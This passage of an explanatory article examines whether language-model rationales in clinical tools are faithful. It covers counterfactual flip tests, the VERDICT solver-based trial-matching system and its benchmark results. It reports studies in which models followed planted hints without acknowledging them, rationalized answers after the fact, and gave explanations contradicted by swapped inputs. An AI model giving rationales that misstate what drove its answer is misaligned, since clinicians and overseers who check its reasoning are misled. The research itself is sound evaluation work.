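Carl, Hetz and colleagues also studied trust in a randomized evaluation among clinicians in urological cancer care, *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite. More trust is helpful only when the sources support the answer. Van Dort and Heuss point to research in which even misleading explanations raised users' trust, and a citation to the wrong passage could have the same effect.

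A developer can measure whether users check citations by logging how often they open a source and by including some answers with faulty citations in a supervised trial. If pharmacists approve the dialysis dose in such a trial, the interface should show all of ORL-15 next to the recommendation, with the sentence about dialysis visible.

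## Stating what would change the answer: clinical trial matching with VERDICT

A reader can compare a cited passage with the answer, but can't see whether the stated rationale produced the recommendation. The schema's last field, which records what would change the answer, offers a way to test this. If, according to this field, a different creatinine clearance would change the dose, someone can change that number, ask again and see whether the dose changes. The field also shows a patient rejected from a trial what would have to be different for them to qualify.

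*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) applies this test to clinical trial matching, which means deciding whether a patient meets a trial's eligibility criteria. In one case, LLMMatch, a program that prompts a language model once for the decision, rejected a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnea. It gave his age as the decisive reason, although the trial's criteria set no age limit. If age was the real reason, changing his record to make him an adult should reverse the decision.

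### The flip test

The researchers call their measure the pivotal flip rate:

pivotal flip rate = (cases where the decision reverses once the stated conditions change) ÷ (all cases with a valid changed record)

They applied it to patients each program had rejected. GPT-5 edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer held. A second GPT-5 call discarded edits that did not address the stated reasons, created a new obstacle or made the record medically incoherent. The program that had rejected the patient then judged the edited record. The last column of the table gives the rates corrected using a clinician's review of 16 to 18 edits per program.

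| Program | Decisions reversed | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| TrialGPT, GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMMatch asked to list the necessary changes, GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| LLMMatch, GPT-4.1 | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| ZSPM, GPT-4.1 | 26.6% | 24.1% |

ZSPM, a published program that checks each criterion in turn, still rejected almost three-quarters of the patients after the edits had removed the obstacles it had listed. Prompting LLMMatch to list what would have to change improved its results by only 8.8 points. After correction, the gain is 4.4 points, and zero is within the margin of error.

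A rejection can remain after the edit even if the stated reason was true. If a patient fails two criteria and the program gives only one, fixing that one should not change the rejection. The stated reason is then incomplete rather than false, but a patient who acted on it would still be turned away.

The flip rate also ignores the size of the change. A program could score 100% by listing every criterion in the trial, which would be useless to a reader who wants the smallest set of facts. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both the flip rate and the size of the change. They asked seven models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, to make simple predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million. The models then had to edit the description, in a fixed JSON format, so that their own prediction would change.

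Without further instruction, the changes nearly always worked but were far too large. When o3 had to push a house above the price limit, 46% of the time it returned the largest house the test allowed. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and on predictions of income the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tests, the models found the exact smallest change in 14.9% of cases.

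These models are old, and larger ones may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and found that each doubling in size added 12 percentage points to the share of changes that reversed the model's decision. In the trial-matching test, however, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1 with the same step-by-step prompt. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking for the key rationale first made the changes smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to reverse the decision. Putting the rationale before the list of conditions is good for accuracy, but it may therefore make the list look more reliable than it is.

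### Do rationales reflect what drives the answer?

Other researchers have tested rationales by removing the information the rationales cite. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then blanked out the part of the question behind one reasoning step at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time (21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones).

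Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalize them afterward. Another explanation is that exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. Some of the changes may also be random, because models changed their answers more often on questions where their answers already varied between identical runs.

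Hints provide clearer evidence, because the researchers know what they added. When Afolabi and colleagues appended a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. In a hospital, a colleague's guess in the patient's notes could act as a hint, while the model's rationale cites only the prescribing guide.

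The best evidence for rationales comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted what each would answer about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some access to its own criteria.

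But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

The rationale field therefore carries some information about the model, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether a rationale is faithful or misleading. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a rationale can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. Only an intervention, such as changing a fact and asking again, can test whether it did.

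### How VERDICT derives a decision

In VERDICT, a clinical trial matching system, language models handle the text and a solver makes the decision. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

1. A language model translates the trial's criteria into logical conditions, each linked to its source text. Together they form the rules, φ.
2. A language model looks in the patient's record for the value that each condition needs. If the record contains the value, the condition is marked "observed". If it doesn't, a written policy may supply a default, and the condition is marked "imputed". If the policy supplies nothing, the condition stays "unresolved". The observed and imputed values form the patient's facts, *S*.
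3. The solver checks whether φ and *S* can both hold. If they can, the patient is eligible, and otherwise the patient is ineligible.
4. A second solver, which handles a problem called MaxSMT, finds the smallest reversing change. For a rejected patient, it keeps the rules fixed and gives up as few of the patient's facts as possible. It also assigns values to the unresolved conditions, and these become the stated assumptions. For an accepted patient, it requires the rules to fail and gives up as few facts and assumptions as possible.
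5. A language model puts the result into words. It has no say in the decision.

### An invented trial with a missing laboratory value

Suppose a trial of orlavin accepts adults with a creatinine clearance of at least 30 mL/min who have taken no other antibiotic for seven days. A 74-year-old patient took amoxicillin three days ago, and her record contains no creatinine clearance. In the solver's language, the problem looks like this:

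```
(declare-const age Int)
(declare-const clearance Real)
(declare-const days_since_antibiotic Int)

; the trial's rules
(assert (>= age 18))
(assert (>= clearance 30.0))
(assert (>= days_since_antibiotic 7))

; the patient's record
(assert (= age 74))
(assert (= days_since_antibiotic 3))

(check-sat)
```

Three days can't also be seven or more, so the solver returns "unsat" and the patient is ineligible. The second solver can make the statements consistent by dropping a single fact, the three-day gap, so the pivotal condition is a gap of at least seven days since the last antibiotic.

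Four days later, with no further antibiotics, the solver returns "sat" and the patient becomes eligible. But the solver has filled in an assumed kidney function value of 30 or more. The text should report that requirement rather than the arbitrary number the solver chose. The earlier rejection should have mentioned the requirement too, because otherwise she might wait four days and then fail a blood test.

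The policy for missing values can decide the case. Once seven days have passed, the same record gives three different results:

| Policy for an unreported creatinine clearance | Status | Decision | Result that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it open | Unresolved | Eligible, assuming at least 30 | Below 30 |
| Treat it as normal | Imputed | Eligible | Below 30 |
| Treat it as failing | Imputed | Ineligible | 30 or more |

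In the first two rows, a clearance below 30, an age of 17 or a recent dose of antibiotics would each reverse the decision. VERDICT gives every fact the same weight, so these changes count as equally small and the solver could return any of them. A developer should hold constant the facts that can't change, such as a minimum age already reached, and give missing values a lower weight so that the solver changes them first.

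VERDICT also resolves open questions in the patient's favor. In one real output, it declared a 65-year-old man eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lungs because he was over 18, and left 12 items to confirm at a visit. That is reasonable for a first screening, where staff will check the rest. A system that recommends doses needs a third outcome, which the same solver can provide if the developer also uses it to check whether the facts are compatible with breaking the rules. Here a clearance of 40 would satisfy the rules but 25 would break them, so the record doesn't settle the question. The software should then return "insufficient_evidence" and name the missing test.

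### Accuracy on two benchmarks

The researchers tested VERDICT on 552 patient-trial pairs from SIGIR, a 2016 collection, and 363 from TREC 2021, a public evaluation of search systems. The scores are F1 for decisions to accept a patient.

| Benchmark | Model | VERDICT | Best program without a solver | Earlier solver-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 | not tested |
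| SIGIR | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 | not tested |
| SIGIR | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 | not tested |
| TREC 2021 | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| TREC 2021 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| TREC 2021 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.470 |

VERDICT came first in every row, though its lead with GPT-4.1 is within the margin of error. A solver alone doesn't explain the gains, because the earlier solver-based program did no better than the best language-only one.

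The SIGIR labels come from a vote across five GPT-5 prompts, so scores on that benchmark partly measure agreement with another language model. People labeled the TREC benchmark, but it covers only the 363 of 1,000 sampled pairs for which a translated trial was available. If the missing trials were harder to translate, the results overstate VERDICT's performance.

Independent work supports the approach. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built with three open models. On 200 pairs from TREC 2023, average accuracy rose from 58.0% when the models decided directly to 74.3% with a solver. With the solver, the system correctly rejected more of the ineligible patients (69.3%, up from 24.7%) but found fewer of the eligible ones (79.3%, down from 91.3%).

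Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. VERDICT points out that staff will catch a wrongly accepted patient at screening, but that nobody reviews a patient the software never put forward. F1 gives no extra weight to missing an eligible patient.

### Missing evidence

Most of VERDICT's errors came from missing information. With GPT-5-mini, it disagreed with the TREC labels on 59 pairs, and the researchers traced each one:

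| Source of the disagreement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence filled in differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| Benchmark judged relevance more broadly than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Wrong translation into logic | 10 |
| Criteria that no patient record can settle | 3 |
| Trial text incomplete | 1 |

The benchmark states no policy for missing values, so the 31 cases are partly disagreements about what the policy should be. The choice affects fairness. Treating every unreported finding as failing will reject more patients with sparse records, and the researchers note that sparse records are associated with factors such as language and insurance status. They did not measure the effect because synthetic records can't show it.

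A written policy helps only if the system follows it. The researchers compared the decisions of language-only programs with those that an explicit policy required. ZSPM with GPT-5 agreed 62.8% of the time without the policy, 66.3% with the policy in the prompt, and 69.4% with verified conditions and values added. When the software also applied the policy to each condition, so that the model only had to combine the results, agreement rose to 81.1%. Agreement at that last stage ranged from 71.4% to 81.1% across the programs. For LLMMatch, putting the policy in the prompt slightly lowered agreement.

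Combining known values is a job for ordinary software. In the orlavin trial, three comparisons joined by "and" would do it without a solver. A solver becomes useful when criteria contain nested exceptions, or when someone needs the smallest change that would reverse the answer.

Qu and colleagues also fill gaps by having a model infer facts that the record implies. One trial requires a score of at least 3 on the ECOG scale, meaning the patient spends more than half the day in a bed or chair. The notes give no score but describe a man who walks independently and shops for groceries. Without an inferred score, the solver could accept him. The researchers compared versions with and without inference by weakening or removing such clues in records that both had judged correctly. The version with inference stayed right in 98.0% of cases, and the one without it in 91.5%. On TREC 2021, however, inference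 lowered accuracy slightly, from 70.3% to 69.1%. An inferred fact is an assumption, so the output should list it as one.

### What the guarantee covers

VERDICT proves that its system's flip rate is 100%, but only within the formal representation, where changing the pivotal conditions must reverse the decision. The proof does not cover errors in translating the text into that representation.

The guarantee does not ensure a correct decision if the model mistranslates a rule. Suppose the model drops the negation in the orlavin trial, so that the rule requires an antibiotic within the past seven days. The solver then accepts the patient who took amoxicillin three days ago. This decision is wrong, even though it follows from the rules, the stated conditions would reverse it, and the flip rate is still 100%.

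In the full test, where language models had to read the edited records again, VERDICT reversed 84.3% of its decisions, compared with 65.0% for the best language-only program. But the evidence is weak. The GPT-5 check accepted only 67% of the edits made for VERDICT, compared with 95% for LLMMatch, and a clinician judged 7 of 15 accepted edits valid. The corrected estimate is 80.9%, with a range from 56% to 95%. All of these tests start with a rejected patient. Nobody tested whether the stated conditions would turn an acceptance into a rejection, as the dialysis warning would in a dosing system, and that direction matters more for safety.

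In an audit by another language model, 99.6% of 1,092 single conditions kept their meaning in translation, but only 94.3% of 348 complete criteria were judged fully correct. That left 20 faulty criteria across 40 trials, mostly because of wrong nesting or mishandled negation. At least four trials also lost part of a numerical range, for example when "aged 18 to 65" became "age at least 18". Translation errors changed only 2.8% of the TREC decisions, since many have no effect on a particular patient. For example, losing the upper age limit doesn't affect a 50-year-old, though it would wrongly make a 70-year-old meet the age requirement.

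The list of assumptions can also mislead. If a trial requires a fever or a positive culture and the patient has a fever, the culture result has no effect on the decision. The solver still assigns the result a value, and that value appears in the list like any other assumption.

Errors can also enter before or during the final wording. For the boy with sleep apnea, VERDICT listed "stable medical history with no change in medications" as a criterion he met, but also listed a change in medication among the items to confirm. Three other programs correctly reported that his record didn't mention medication.

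Clinicians may like such texts regardless. In blind comparisons, a clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale to ZSPM's in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. Against LLMMatch, VERDICT won 11, tied two and lost three. The clinician reviewers were coauthors who knew the study's aims, and one rating scale rewarded stating unresolved information and the conditions that would change the decision, which is what VERDICT adds. In four of the sampled cases, ZSPM's decision matched the reference label and VERDICT's did not, yet the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in three of them and called the fourth a tie. The researchers warn that a formal-looking trace may lead reviewers to examine the underlying evidence less carefully.

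### Which questions can be put into logic

This method needs conditions someone can list in advance, values a record can supply, and a document that states how the conditions combine. The orlavin guide qualifies because it sets doses by creatinine clearance and excludes patients on dialysis. Many insurance rules, filing deadlines and eligibility tests for benefits also qualify. Real records will be harder to work with than those in these experiments, which were synthetic, short and mostly free of contradictions.

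The solver is a poor fit for questions that require weighing factors against each other. US copyright law lists four factors for fair use but no formula for combining them, so translating them into logic would require inventing one. Phrases in medical guidelines such as "if clinically appropriate" pose a similar problem. A developer can leave such a condition unresolved and pass it to a person, but if most of the conditions are like this, the solver has little to decide.

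Each document needs to be translated only once, because every later case can use the same rules. An expert can therefore check the logical version of a guideline when it enters the collection, just as someone approves the text. This check would catch a dropped negation before it affected any patient, leaving misread patient records as the main source of error.

Where logic doesn't fit, a developer can run the flip test on live answers. According to the orlavin answer, a clearance of 30 or more would change the dose to 500 mg every 12 hours. Software can rerun the same question with a clearance of 35 and compare the doses. Each listed condition requires one more run. Before the pharmacist sees the answer, the system can remove any condition that didn't change it.
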